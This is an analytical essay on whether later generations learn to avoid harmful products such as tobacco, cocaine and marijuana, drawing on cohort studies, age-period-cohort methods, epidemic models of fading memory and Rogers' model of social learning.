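# Does generational learning protect populations from harmful technologies?

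## What would it mean for a society to learn, and how could we tell?

Generational learning is the idea that people born later suffer less harm from a technology because they know, believe or value something that its earlier users did not. Most people encounter the idea as reassurance that, although the first smokers could not have known the risks, their grandchildren know them and stay away. Some people now similarly say that society will adapt to artificial intelligence. The idea matters in practice because a government that accepts it has a reason to wait rather than act against a harmful product.

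Researchers have studied parts of this question for decades, usually under other names. Epidemiologists track smoking and drug use by year of birth, economists try to separate the effect of a tax from the effect of a health warning, and survey teams ask teenagers how dangerous they think a drug is. Tobacco, opioids, gambling machines and social media are the obvious cases to examine, but we can't use them to test the idea of generational learning until we define it more precisely than "people learn".

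### Graham's antibodies

The programmer and investor Paul Graham (2010) wrote in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* that "societies eventually develop antibodies to addictive new things." He observes that liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are concentrated forms of something milder. Technological progress makes things do more of what people want, and some of what people want is bad for them, so the process that improves solar cells also turns opium into heroin.

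Graham's main example is the cigarette. He says it spread like an infection through a population that had never been exposed to it, until even households without smokers, including his parents', kept ashtrays for guests. As people learned of the danger, customs changed, and a habit of film stars became something that small groups of addicts did outside office doors. The antibodies are therefore customs, or shared expectations about what a normal person does. Graham estimates that they took around 100 years to form.

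Graham's estimate of a century is three or four generations. In the United States, cigarette consumption rose from 267 per head in 1914 to more than 4,300 in 1963, according to *Why Do Europeans Smoke More than Americans?* (Cutler and Glaeser, 2009). So the popular story, in which parents get hurt and their children know better, doesn't fit cigarettes, Graham's own leading example.

Graham's essay is also a warning that customs will stop protecting people if new addictions arrive faster than resistance to them forms. He adds that familiar things can become more addictive while people are using them. He says this is how he became addicted to the internet after avoiding most other addictions. A custom may therefore stop working when the product it was suited to changes.

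Graham warns of an acceleration but doesn't measure it; he writes that no one doubts it. It may be open to doubt, since chemists got from opium to heroin long ago and the pleasures that remain may be harder to concentrate. In *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention*, the novelist Cory Doctorow (2018) describes a case in which resistance seems to win. Zynga, the maker of the game FarmVille, found a weak spot in people's attention, but most players grew "callouses" over it. On Doctorow's account, this leaves the company without enough money to find the next weak spot. If that pattern is common, users can develop resistance within a few years, and their resistance can reduce the money companies have for finding new ways to exploit them.

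But in the same passage, Zynga also loses the players who stay hooked. Some run out of money, some develop resistance, and some leave for a richer competitor's product. Only those who develop resistance have learned anything.

### Three tests

The claim that generational learning "protects" a population contains three separate claims, and a technology can pass one while failing another.

1. The decline test: later birth cohorts suffer less harm from the technology than earlier ones did. (A birth cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years.)
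2. The learning test: they suffer less because of something that people learned.
3. The timing test: the protection arrives before the technology has done most of its harm.

Even the decline test is hard to apply, because a cohort can look safe at one age and not at another. In *Age, Period, and Cohort Effects in Alcohol Use in the United States*, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes (2022) describes recent cohorts who drank less than their predecessors as teenagers but quickly increased their drinking once they became adults. The peak age for binge drinking was two years later in 1996–2004 than in 1976–85. Anyone who surveyed only 17-year-olds would have counted this as a success, even though some of the drinking had only moved to later in life.

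The timing test requires knowing the total harm, which nobody knows for a product still on sale, but a rough judgement is often possible. The US Surgeon General warned about smoking in 1964. *The Tobacco and Vapes Act*, a page from the British charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), estimates that smoking has killed 8 million people since 1971. Those people died after the danger was public. Many had started smoking before then and addiction kept them smoking, which is part of why knowledge can come too late for people who already smoke. A society could pass the decline and learning tests on tobacco and still have a poor record on timing.

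### Other reasons for harm to fall

The learning test is the most difficult part, because harm can fall for many reasons that don't involve learning. A law may restrict the product. Its price may rise, or its supply may shrink or change in quality. Users may substitute another harmful product that meets the same want. Doctors may get better at treating the damage. The most vulnerable users may also die or stop using the product, so that those who remain are less vulnerable on average.

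The recent fall in American overdose deaths shows how many causes can operate at once. About 70,000 people died in 2025, 14% fewer than the year before and the third yearly fall in a row, according to PBS's *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025* (2026). Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) reported that researchers could not say with confidence why. Possible explanations included wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, more addiction treatment, and money from opioid lawsuits. University of Maryland researchers pointed instead to Chinese regulations that seem to have made precursor chemicals scarcer. Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* adds changes in the drugs themselves, such as counterfeit pills of more consistent strength.

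KUOW's *8 theories why fentanyl deaths are plummeting* also includes learning. Drug users often told its reporter that they had adapted to fentanyl by smoking it instead of injecting it, trying never to use it alone, and carrying naloxone. These people did learn to reduce a danger, but this isn't obviously *generational* learning, since they were already exposed to it. Fortune also mentions that fewer teenagers are taking up drugs, which fits the generational idea better, though we can't tell the cause from the decline alone.

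The death of vulnerable users is the rival explanation that is easiest to mistake for learning. Epidemiologists call it "depletion of the susceptibles". In a hypothetical population of 10,000 drug users, 1,000 have a 10% risk of dying each year and 9,000 have a 1% risk. In the first year, 190 die. If nobody joins, quits or changes their habits, about 116 die in the eleventh year, a drop of almost 40%. The death rate per user also falls, from 1.9% to about 1.4%, because so many of the high-risk group have died.

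### Why law is a hard case

Law is one of the rival explanations, but it may also be a product of learning. Graham grants that legislation did much to reduce smoking, but argues that it could not have happened if customs hadn't already changed. If he is right, it is a mistake to credit the fall in smoking to law instead of learning, because the legislation was itself a result of learning.

*Youth Smoking, Cigarette Prices, and Anti-Smoking Sentiment* (DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues, 2006) examines how much anti-smoking sentiment matters. Earlier studies had compared American states with high and low cigarette taxes as if the taxes had been set at random, but they had not. Tobacco-growing states and the rest taxed cigarettes about equally between 1921 and 1952. As the public came to worry about smoking and illness, the other states became much more likely to raise their taxes. The paper therefore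 measures sentiment directly. It pools 616,796 people's answers on nine points, such as whether they favoured restrictions on smoking and whether they allowed it at home, and reduces them to one anti-smoking score for each state. Kentucky scored lowest and Utah highest.

Without the sentiment score in the model, a 10% higher price was associated with a smoking rate about 5% to 7.5% lower among young people. With the score included, that association shrank, and the team could not distinguish it from zero. The difference in sentiment between California and Kentucky corresponded to a difference of roughly 12 percentage points in smoking, in a sample where about 23% smoked.

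Price probably has some effect of its own. DeCicca and colleagues caution that they have not isolated the causal effect of sentiment, and in their data for 2000, young adults who already smoked smoked less where cigarettes cost more. *Cigarette Taxes and Youth Smoking*, which used a different set of youth surveys, found that large state tax increases were associated with significantly less smoking among the young. But a state's cigarette tax partly reflects what its residents already think about smoking, and a study that ignores this will attribute some of the effect of their attitudes to the tax.

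A British law that received royal assent on 29 April 2026 makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). The Maldives enacted a similar policy in May 2025, according to the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act*. In the summer of 2030, a British 21-year-old born on 31 December 2008 will be able to buy cigarettes, and one born a day later will not. If the younger group smokes less, the statistics will show a difference between birth cohorts without any difference in what the two groups know. The law came after decades of research and campaigning, so some people did learn, but they need not have been the people the law protects.

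Generational learning requires that the people born later know, believe or value something, so a teenager who avoids cigarettes only because no shop will sell them does not qualify. That teenager is protected by a law that resulted from other people's learning. This protection is real, and it may be the main kind that societies manage. But it does not support the adaptation assumption, the use of "society will adapt" as a reason to accept a technology's risk without other protection, because if society adapts by passing laws, its ability to adapt is not a reason to go without them.

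### Age, period and cohort

When harm among the young falls, researchers distinguish three kinds of effect to find out whether the young have changed or only their circumstances (Bell, 2020, *Age period cohort analysis*). Age effects come from getting older. Period effects come from the calendar year and reach people of every age, such as the effects of a war, a recession or a shortage. Cohort effects come from when people were born, and so from the habits and norms they grew up with. Generational learning should appear as a cohort effect, and a general rise in price as a period effect.

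Now take an invented product. In 2005, 30% of 20-year-olds use it; in 2025, 10% do. Comparing people of the same age rules out ageing as the explanation, but two others remain. Perhaps the people born in 2005 grew up knowing something that the people born in 1985 did not. Or perhaps the product became expensive in the meantime, and people of any age would have cut back. A natural remedy is to survey older people as well. Suppose the results are these:

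| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-olds | 30% | 10% |
| 40-year-olds | 50% | 30% |

Two explanations match all four numbers exactly. The numbers seem at first to favour the cohort explanation, in which each later year of birth lowers use by one percentage point, and age and calendar year make no difference. This would explain why 30% of people born in 1985 used the product at age 20 and 30% still do at 40. In the other explanation, each calendar year lowers everyone's use by one point, each year of age raises it by one point, and year of birth makes no difference. The rate for people born in 1985 would then have stayed at 30% because it fell 20 points over those 20 calendar years and rose 20 points as they aged.

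The trouble is arithmetical. Birth year equals calendar year minus age, so anyone who knows two of the three knows the third. Write the rate of use as

use = constant + *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year.

Adding any number *v* to *a* and to *c*, and subtracting it from *p*, changes the prediction by *v* × (age − year + birth year), which is always zero. In the example, the values (*a*, *p*, *c*) could be (0, 0, −1), (1, −1, 0), (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), or infinitely many other combinations. Statisticians call this set of equally good answers the "line of solutions".

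*Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that the problem of separating these effects remains under any study design, even if researchers could observe the entire population. Drug researchers have known this since at least 1984, when O'Malley, Bachman and Johnston wrote in *Period, age, and cohort effects on substance use among American youth, 1976-82* that there is no definitive way to separate the effects and that any interpretation is open to debate.

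Knowledge from outside the data can help. Suppose a researcher has good reason to think that use of the invented product never rises between the ages of 20 and 40, because hardly anyone takes it up after 20. Then *a* cannot be positive, so *c* must be −1 or lower. This result supports the cohort explanation, but only under the assumption about ageing, and a critic who rejects the assumption can reject the result. The sociologists Ethan Fosse and Christopher Winship have developed this approach, known as bounding. Its great merit is that everyone can see which assumptions the result depends on.

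Bell strongly criticizes methods that are said to give an answer without such assumptions, arguing that the assumptions are still there but hidden. One popular model, he argues, usually assumes that there is no cohort trend. A researcher who used it to look for generational learning would have ruled out most of what they were looking for before they began. Bell's view is contested, and *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (2019) reports little agreement on the right method after hundreds, if not thousands, of articles.

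The problem affects only steady trends, so researchers can still detect sudden breaks, such as the mark that the influenza pandemic of 1919 left on particular birth cohorts. A ban that begins with a single date of birth should also leave a visible step. But customs that take 100 years to form will look much more like a steady trend, which is where the method is weakest. Researchers who establish a cohort effect must also show that learning produced it, as the British law illustrates.

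### What evidence would favour learning?

If tables of age and birth year cannot settle the matter, the case for learning has to rest on details that its rivals would not predict. Sometimes a single survey contains the contrast. Monitoring the Future, an American study, questions high school seniors every year and follows some of them into adulthood. O'Malley, Bachman and Johnston (1989), in *Period, Age, and Cohort Effects on Substance Use Among Young Americans*, used it to examine the years 1976 to 1986. Marijuana use fell, apparently because perceived risk had gone up: more young people thought regular use harmful. Use of tranquilizers, barbiturates and amphetamines fell too, but there the likelier cause was that doctors had been writing fewer prescriptions. Two declines among the same young people in the same decade can have quite different causes. (Nor need a learned decline last. Johnston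 also gave the name "generational forgetting" to the loss of a drug's bad reputation among young people who never saw its harm.)

One useful sign that a society has learned is that use of a harmful product falls before the law changes, although an early fall doesn't show that the lesson will last. American cigarette consumption dropped by 3% from 1952 to 1953 and by another 6% the year after, following press reports that linked smoking with cancer and more than a decade before federal warning labels. Cutler and Glaeser treat this as good circumstantial evidence that beliefs changed behaviour, and an executive of the American Tobacco Company noted at the time that people blamed the "cancer scare". But the industry advertised heavily, smokers switched to filters, and consumption rose again from 1954 to 1963.

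A fall in use is stronger evidence of learning if the product has become cheaper or easier to get, since either change would normally increase use. Relative to other goods, cigarettes cost 37% less in the United States than in Europe, which by a standard estimate should have led Americans to smoke nearly 20% more. Yet 19% of American adults smoked in 2000, compared with a European average of 30%. Americans were also somewhat more likely to believe that smoking was harmful (91%, compared with 84% of Europeans), and Cutler and Glaeser calculate that this difference explains between a quarter and a half of the gap in smoking.

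That estimate should be treated with caution because it relies on two surveys that asked different questions. Cutler and Glaeser offer a better check by comparing smoking rates across incomes. A high price should deter the poor most, whereas a belief that smoking kills should deter the rich most, since they have the most to gain from a long life. In the United States, 21% of the richest quarter smoked, compared with 31% of the poorest quarter, while in Europe the two groups hardly differed. This is the pattern we would expect from beliefs. But Cutler and Glaeser trace those beliefs to researchers, campaigners and, above all, government information campaigns, so even this favourable case involved a good deal of deliberate public effort.

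The last sign is that caution carries over to similar products. Someone who has learned that nicotine is addictive has a reason to be wary of vapes as well as cigarettes, while someone who has learned only that cigarettes are unfashionable may take up vaping. Both would appear as successes in a survey of smoking. The British act that phases out tobacco sales also bans the advertising of vapes, so ministers evidently did not want to depend on caution carrying over. Given Graham's warning, this sign may be the most important. Caution that carries over gives people some resistance to a new product from the start, so protection need not take another 100 years. Without it, they have to begin again each time, however well they learned to avoid the last product.

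## How do generations learn about a danger, and how do they forget it?

Whether people apply their caution to a new product depends partly on how they learned it. Someone who watched an older brother deteriorate on crack knows something different from someone who had a school lesson about drugs. People can learn of a danger from their own experience, from seeing others harmed, from parents and schools, from published research, or from norms of disapproval. All of these require somebody, at some point, to notice the harm and trace it to the product.

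### How the lesson arrives

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, gives the example of a rat that eats an unfamiliar food, gets sick and avoids it from then on. The rat can learn this because the sickness follows soon after the meal. With addictive drugs, the pleasure comes before the harm. The economists Moore and Pacula (2021) point out in *Causes and Consequences of Illicit Drug Epidemics* that people can't know what a drug is worth to them until they have taken it. Users may therefore learn the wrong lesson at first, and may be addicted by the time they learn the right one. Generational learning is supposed to spare later users this experience.

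People who see a danger harm someone else can learn to avoid it without being harmed themselves. In VICE's *Why Every Generation Freaks Out About a New Drug*, the historian David Courtwright describes black American teenagers in the 1990s who would see a "thirsty crackhead" and decide to smoke marijuana instead. People could learn about crack this way because the damage was quick, conspicuous and hard to blame on anything else. By contrast, lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette and many smokers never get it, so nobody could have worked out the connection by looking around the neighbourhood.

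A drug can look harmless despite conspicuous addicts if light users far outnumber them. Behrens and Tragler (2001), who review mathematical models of the American cocaine epidemic, note that many light users hold jobs, look after families and show no obvious ill effects.

Parents can teach teenagers about dangers they are too young to have seen, but only if the teenagers listen. *Age-specific multi-state drug initiation models* (2001) starts from the possibility that a 16-year-old will copy an 18-year-old and do the opposite of whatever the parents' generation seems to be doing. Schools can require pupils to attend prevention lessons, but that doesn't guarantee the lessons will work. In a survey of German secondary schools, *Risk factors for adolescent cannabis use following partial cannabis legalization in Germany*, pupils who had received cannabis prevention lessons were about as likely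 to use cannabis as those who had not. The estimate is imprecise and comes from a single point in time, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

Published research matters most when the harm is too slow or too thinly spread for anyone to see. It depends on someone counting the cases and on the experts being right. In 1884 Sigmund Freud praised cocaine and wrote that it produced no compulsive desire for more. Moore and Pacula report that stories of chronic addiction were circulating by the late 1880s and that recognition of the danger had spread by the turn of the century. The harm lag, the time between a product's wide adoption and public knowledge of its harm, was fairly short, but expert opinion had at first made matters worse.

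Evidence on American teenagers suggests that norms of disapproval may not last long once the reason for them is gone. Norms otherwise look like the best way to pass a lesson between generations, since people can follow a norm without knowing the reason for it. Between 1991 and 1997, the perceived risk of regular marijuana use fell by 21 percentage points among high school seniors. The disapproval they perceived among their friends dropped sharply from 1993. These findings come from the Monitoring the Future survey, as reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Supply Reduction Has Little Or No Impact On Substance Use*. The survey's researchers think that beliefs about risk change first and that disapproval follows.

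### Perceived risk and drug use

Monitoring the Future asks high school seniors whether they use each drug, how risky they think it is, whether they disapprove of it, and how easily they could get it. Its researchers linked the fall in marijuana use after 1979 to rising perceived risk, but another possible explanation was that teenagers had become more conservative in general.

*Explaining the Recent Decline in Marijuana Use* tested this on the classes of 1976 to 1986. Truancy, religious commitment and evenings away from home were good predictors of which students used marijuana, but they had not changed enough over the decade to explain the decline, whereas beliefs about marijuana had. The team later extended the analysis to 1996, with about 61,000 seniors and 170,000 younger students. Marijuana use had risen again by then, and declines in perceived risk and disapproval could account for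 the rise, just as increases in both had accounted for the earlier fall.

The timing also suggests that perceived risk affects marijuana use. Perceived risk stopped falling among 8th and 10th graders in 1996, and use stopped rising a year or two later, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Disapproval of Marijuana Use Among Youth in the US*. The effect of perceived risk is still hard to isolate, because marijuana's price probably contributed to the decline in use in the 1980s.

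Cocaine is a better example. Moore and Pacula cite figures showing that the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell from 12.2 million in 1985 to 6.2 million in 1990. Over much of this period, cocaine was getting cheaper and students said it was getting easier to obtain. Both changes should have increased use. Grossman, Chaloupka and Brown found in *The Demand for Cocaine by Young Adults* that young adults use less cocaine when it costs more. But young people's belief that cocaine was dangerous grew dramatically, which would be expected to reduce use.

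Depletion of the susceptibles can't explain much of the decline among high school seniors, because every survey draws on a fresh class. The survey omits dropouts, however, who may have behaved differently. Law enforcement, another possible explanation, had little effect on price. In one estimate that Moore and Pacula cite, an increase in drug prisoners from 82,000 to 376,000 raised retail cocaine prices by only 5% to 15%. But fear of arrest might have deterred teenagers without affecting the price. Behrens and Tragler also mention a sharp price rise in late 1989, which could have contributed late in the decline.

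It is less clear that the learning was generational. Cocaine use halved in five years across the population, so many of the people who stopped must have been adults who had already been exposed, which looks like a period effect. But from 1992 to 2002, the average age of people entering treatment for cocaine rose by about 0.6 years a year. It would have stayed roughly level if young addicts had kept arriving as before, as it did for alcohol and other drugs, and risen by a full year each year if nobody had joined or left. Moore and Pacula interpret the rise as a strong cohort effect, in which younger people were not replacing the ageing users.

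Beliefs about cannabis may affect whether people use it, but the reverse is also possible. Someone who tries cannabis and enjoys it may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. In the German survey, students who thought cannabis much healthier than cigarettes had 22.5 times the odds of using it, compared with those who thought the two similarly harmful, but either the belief or the use could have come first. *Association of cigarette and e-cigarette use with cannabis-related risk perceptions and intentions* describes research by Salloum and colleagues that found effects in both directions, with stronger evidence that beliefs change use.

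For crack, the reverse effect could only have been small. About 4.1% of seniors in 1986 had used it in the past year. Even if all of them had called it safe and the next class had contained no users, perceived risk would have risen by only about four points. The effect could have been larger for marijuana, since 27.6% of Americans aged 12 to 25 were current users in 1979, according to *Marijuana legalization and historical trends in marijuana use among US residents*.

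Perceived risk is also hard to measure reliably. *Abrupt peaks in perceived risk of occasional drug use* reports that when a Spanish school survey changed the order of its questions in 2006, the share of students who thought occasional cocaine use could cause many problems jumped from about a third to 70%, then fell to around half in later surveys. Laws can also shift beliefs. In Canada, *Legalizing Youth-Friendly Cannabis Edibles and Extracts and Adolescent Cannabis Use* found that legalization was associated with a drop of 5.6 percentage points in the share of adolescents who saw moderate or great harm in occasional cannabis smoking. A belief that predicts drug use may therefore be partly a result of the law.

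The relationship between perceived risk and marijuana use has also weakened since the 1990s. Perceived risk was still falling among 10th and 12th graders in 2011, which suggested that use would rise. Use did rise until 2013, but *Trends in Marijuana Use among Adolescents in the United States* reports that current use fell overall, from 23.1% in 2011 to 15.8% in 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the steep drop in 2021, but not the decline between 2015 and 2017. Lifestyle factors such as evenings out, which did not explain the trends of the 1980s, may matter more now. Perceived risk seems to be one of several influences on drug use, and its strength varies from period to period.

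### Generational forgetting

If beliefs protect teenagers, the protection lasts only as long as new teenagers acquire the beliefs. Lloyd Johnston, the social psychologist who led Monitoring the Future for four decades, used the term "generational forgetting" for what happens when they don't. In a passage in Drug Policy Facts' *Generational Forgetting*, he and his colleagues give LSD and methamphetamine as examples. Both were popular in the 1960s, lost favour as people recognized their effects, and returned in the 1990s.

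The name is slightly misleading, because no individual has to forget anything. The 17-year-olds who saw what LSD did to their friends still remembered it at 40, but by then other 17-year-olds had taken their place. An American high school replaces all its students every four years, so a lesson known only to students can disappear in much less than a human generation. Forgetting speeds up when the lesson works, because once few people use a drug, the next class sees few casualties.

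Older drug users could in principle pass their knowledge on, but the sociologist Craig Reinarman argues in VICE that policy prevents this. He says users gradually work out ways to manage a drug's risks. Because drug education consists mainly of "just say no", it doesn't teach those methods, and each cohort has to start again.

Forgetting a drug's dangers does not guarantee that its use will rise again. Johnston and colleagues reported in 2014 that 8th graders saw less risk in LSD than before and that more of them said they had never heard of it. But the drug had been scarce since about 2001, probably because the authorities had closed a major laboratory, and the researchers warned only that use could rise if supply recovered. The hypothesis is rather hard to refute, because its defenders can always blame a lack of supply when use of a forgotten drug doesn't rise. The best evidence for it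 is a case in which perceived risk falls before use rises, as happened with marijuana in the 1990s.

The historian David Musto made a parallel argument about policymakers. According to *Generational forgetting* (Clark, 2012), he argued that governments relax the rules on a drug, use and harm increase, and governments respond to the harm by tightening the rules again. Musto's example is opiate prohibition. Johnston's is the minimum drinking age in the United States. After 1971, 29 states lowered it, alcohol-related accidents followed, and most states had raised it to 21 by the end of the 1980s.

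The drinking-age example is an imperfect fit because the whole episode took under twenty years, so many of the voters and legislators who reversed the policy must have been around when it began. They saw the result and changed course, which is learning without any turnover of generations. Musto's longer cycles are better candidates for forgetting. In 1910 President Taft called cocaine "more appalling in its effects" than any other habit-forming drug in the country, yet the next American cocaine epidemic peaked around 1980.

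### A model of fading memory

*A Dynamic Model of Drug Initiation* (Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues, 2000) turns the mechanism in Musto's account into a mathematical model. It classes cocaine users as heavy if they take the drug at least weekly and as light otherwise. Light users draw in new users, because most people first get a drug from a friend or sibling who seems fine. Other people can see what has happened to heavy users, and this deters them from starting.

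In this first version, a heavy user who died or recovered stopped deterring anyone at once, as if everybody had instantly forgotten. Behrens and Tragler describe how later versions added a memory. The most developed one counts the years that people have spent in heavy use and lets that total fade. In simplified notation, with *L* for light users, *H* for heavy users and *Y* for remembered years of heavy use, the yearly changes are:

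- change in *L* = *I* − (*q* + *e*)*L*
- change in *H* = *eL* − *xH*
- change in *Y* = *H* − *dY*

Here *I* is the number of people who start each year, *q* is the rate at which light users quit, *e* the rate at which they escalate to heavy use, *x* the rate at which heavy users stop or die, and *d* the rate at which memory fades. Initiation is *I* = *k* + *rLR*. A few people (*k*) start each year from curiosity alone, and each light user recruits *rR* others, where *R* is the drug's reputation. Reputation is 1 when nobody remembers any harm and falls towards 0 as *Y* grows relative to *L*.

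When a drug is new, nobody remembers any harm, so light users recruit freely and their numbers climb. Some become heavy users, but this takes time, and the memory of harm builds up later still. Eventually the drug's reputation is bad enough that recruits no longer replace the light users who leave, and light use falls. Heavy use falls more slowly, since heavy cocaine use lasts about 12 years on average, according to *Markov chain modeling of initiation and demand* (2004). Once the heavy users have gone, nothing replenishes the memory of harm, *Y*. It fades until the drug's reputation has recovered and the few remaining users begin to recruit again.

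How quickly people forget determines how long the protection lasts. If there are no new heavy users and memory decays at a rate *d*, memory after *t* years is its starting level multiplied by e^(−*dt*), so it halves every ln 2 / *d* years. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 a year, it halves about every seven years.

| Yearly decay rate | Half-life | Memory left after 30 years | Memory left after 70 years |
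|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 55% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 22% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 7 years | 5% | 0.1% |

Suppose light use stays at a constant low level and an epidemic leaves behind eight times the memory needed to stop recruitment from taking off. At a decay rate of 0.1 per year, memory halves about every seven years, so the protection lasts three half-lives, or about 21 years. An epidemic that caused twice the suffering, and so left twice as much memory, would protect people for only about seven years longer.

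The models do not imply that every drug epidemic must recur. Behrens and Tragler report that the more strongly memory deters use, the less likely a society is to have repeated epidemics. In *High and Low Frequency Oscillations in Drug Epidemics*, Caulkins, Gragnani and colleagues (2005) fitted a related model to American cocaine data and got a single peak followed by a decline towards a steady level. But small changes to the parameters produced cycles about as long as the gap between the peaks of 1910 and 1980.

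Drug use can rise and fall in cycles even if no individual forgets the danger. In the model in *Age-specific multi-state drug initiation models*, older users deter young people from starting, but when those users die, no one is left to deter the next cohort. With marijuana data, the model's peaks come one to two generations apart. These waves appear only if heavy users have a moderate deterrent effect. If the effect is very weak, drug use settles at a high level, and if it is very strong, drug use settles at a low level.

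The models are useful for showing that Musto's story is coherent, but their builders assumed, rather than discovered, that heavy users deter others from starting. They chose their formula for initiation from about 60 candidates, partly by how well it matched the data from 1970 to 1991. Behrens and Tragler acknowledge that adding the first form of memory hardly changed the modelled course of the epidemic. We therefore can't learn from the cocaine data whether memory matters, let alone how quickly it fades.

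Adding memory to the model did change the policy advice. The version without memory sometimes implied that treating addicts was counterproductive, because recovery removed a warning to others. Once memory was included, society could treat people and still remember what had happened to them, provided somebody kept reminding it. Even then, Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues (2002), in *Why present-oriented societies undergo cycles of drug epidemics*, found that if memory fades moderately quickly and a society does not care a good deal about its future, the treatment policy that looks best to it leads to repeated epidemics, because the harm from the next one is too far off to count for much.

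### When copying elders pays

Forgetting can also be useful, because the lessons a generation inherits may be wrong or may concern products that are no longer sold. Rogers's model of cultural evolution shows when inherited knowledge is worth having.

Rogers imagines a population in which some individuals investigate the world for themselves and others copy a random member of the previous generation. Behaving correctly brings a benefit *b*. Investigating always gives the right answer but uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit, which leaves *b*(1 − *c*). In the simplest version, copying uses up none of the benefit, but in each generation the environment changes with probability *u*, and old information is then no better than a guess.

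If everyone else investigates, a lone copier gets information that is one generation old and worth *b*(1 − *u*) on average. Copying is therefore better than investigating only if *u* is smaller than *c*. Suppose investigating uses up 30% of the benefit (*c* = 0.3). If the chance of a disturbance is 10% per generation (*u* = 0.1), the copier gets 0.9*b* on average, while an investigator gets 0.7*b*. If the chance is 40%, the copier gets only 0.6*b* and would do better to investigate.

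What counts as "slow enough" therefore depends on how dangerous it is to find out for oneself. Trying heroin is extremely dangerous, so even outdated advice about it may be well worth having. Advice about last decade's product is worth much less if the company has since changed it. Such advice can also be too narrow, as in Clark's example of young people who increasingly saw cigarettes as dangerous and took up hookah instead.

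The model also implies that copying eventually leaves the population no better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox. As copying spreads, more people copy from other copiers, and the information in circulation gets older. In the example with a 10% chance of disturbance, copying spreads until about 74% of the population does it. At that point copiers also receive 0.7*b* on average, exactly what everyone would have received if nobody had copied. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) calls copiers "information scroungers" because they benefit from the investigators' work and add nothing new to it.

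Human culture has plainly done better than this. In *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, which follows the approach of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, the main function of social learning is to help people cope with varying environments. *Model 18*, a tutorial on Rogers's model, includes a strategy that avoids the paradox and raises the population's average, in which learners copy first and investigate only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. But this requires them to notice a bad result in time. A teenager who copied a smoking parent in 1940 and checked a year later would have found nothing wrong.

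## Did later generations learn to refuse tobacco?

No product offers better evidence than tobacco that a population can learn across generations. Teenagers in 1940 had no warning about cigarettes, while most people born around 2000 refused to smoke. In 1965, 43% of American adults smoked, according to Hall and Doran's *How Much Can the USA Reduce Health Care Costs by Reducing Smoking?* (2016). By 2021, the share was 11.5%, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In Britain, where about 80% of men smoked in 1950, 9.8% of adults smoked in 2025, according to Clearing the Air's *UK smoking falls below one in 10 ahead of nicotine pouch age restrictions*.

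Tobacco therefore passes the decline test easily but does much worse on timing. Whether it passes the learning test depends on how much of the decline we credit to changes in people's beliefs and how much to government action.

### How long the harm stayed hidden

The harm lag for cigarettes depends on when we say that people had widely adopted them. James Bonsack patented a cigarette-rolling machine in 1881, and manufacturers were soon producing cigarettes far faster than anyone could roll them by hand. But most American tobacco users still chewed it or smoked pipes and cigars, and cigarettes became a mass habit only around the First World War. In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain showed that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. The lag was therefore about 35 years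 from the First World War, or almost 70 from the invention of the machine. (Franz Hermann Müller had published a similar comparison in Germany in 1939, but few people elsewhere took any notice.)

The American government took another 14 years to issue its warning. Luther Terry, the Surgeon General, convened a committee that reviewed about 7,000 scientific articles and consulted more than 150 people. Terry released the committee's report on a Saturday in January 1964 to get the most coverage in the Sunday papers, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014).

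Even then, nobody could have known how dangerous a lifetime of cigarettes was. *Mortality in relation to smoking* reports on 50 years of deaths among British male doctors. At the death rates of the 1950s, a 70-year-old smoker had a 10% chance of living to 90, and a non-smoker had a 12% chance. At the death rates of the 1990s, the smoker's chance was 7% and the non-smoker's was 33%.

Part of the change came from better prevention and treatment of disease, which helped non-smokers much more than smokers. The rest came from differences in how the men had smoked. Men who were old in the 1950s were born around the 1870s, before cigarettes were common, while men who were old in the 1990s had started on cigarettes earlier in life and smoked more of them. Someone who looked only at elderly smokers in 1955 would have concluded that smoking was a minor risk. When a product's worst effects take fifty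 years to appear, even good researchers can't measure its full harm sooner.

### What people born later did

The best British evidence comes from four studies that each followed people born in a particular period, so it doesn't depend on elderly people remembering when they started smoking. Wright, Kock and colleagues (2024) made the four studies comparable in *Cigarette Smoking Across Life from 1946 to 2018*. The table gives the share of each cohort who smoked daily.

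| Year of birth | At age 16 or 17 | At age 42 or 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | – | 33.6% |
| 1958 | 27.7% | 27.3% |
| 1970 | 19.8% | 22.1% |
| 2000–02 | 10.4% | – |

In the cohort born in 1946, 56% of men and 41% of women smoked every day at age 20. About 80% of their fathers smoked, compared with 24% of the fathers of children born in 2000–02. Middle-aged smokers in the 1946 cohort smoked about 20 cigarettes a day, while those in the 1970 cohort smoked fewer than 15.

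Smokers were more likely than non-smokers to drop out of these studies, which could have exaggerated the decline. When Wright and colleagues assumed that every smoker who left had kept smoking, the decline shrank but didn't disappear. The figures can't separate cohort effects from period effects, because the researchers interviewed the three middle-aged groups in 1989, 2000–01 and 2012, and both the law and the price of cigarettes changed between those years.

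Smoking among the young fell even more steeply in Norway. Di Silvestre, Salgado and colleagues (2026), in *Age- and sex-specific smoking trends by birth cohort in Norway, 1978–2024*, used surveys of 78,282 people to estimate the smoking histories of those born between 1950 and 2000. About 70% of men and 66% of women born in 1950 smoked daily at some point in their lives, and the share fell in later cohorts. Among respondents surveyed at ages 15 to 19, more than half of the girls born in 1960 had smoked daily, compared with none of the girls and 3% of the boys born in 2000.

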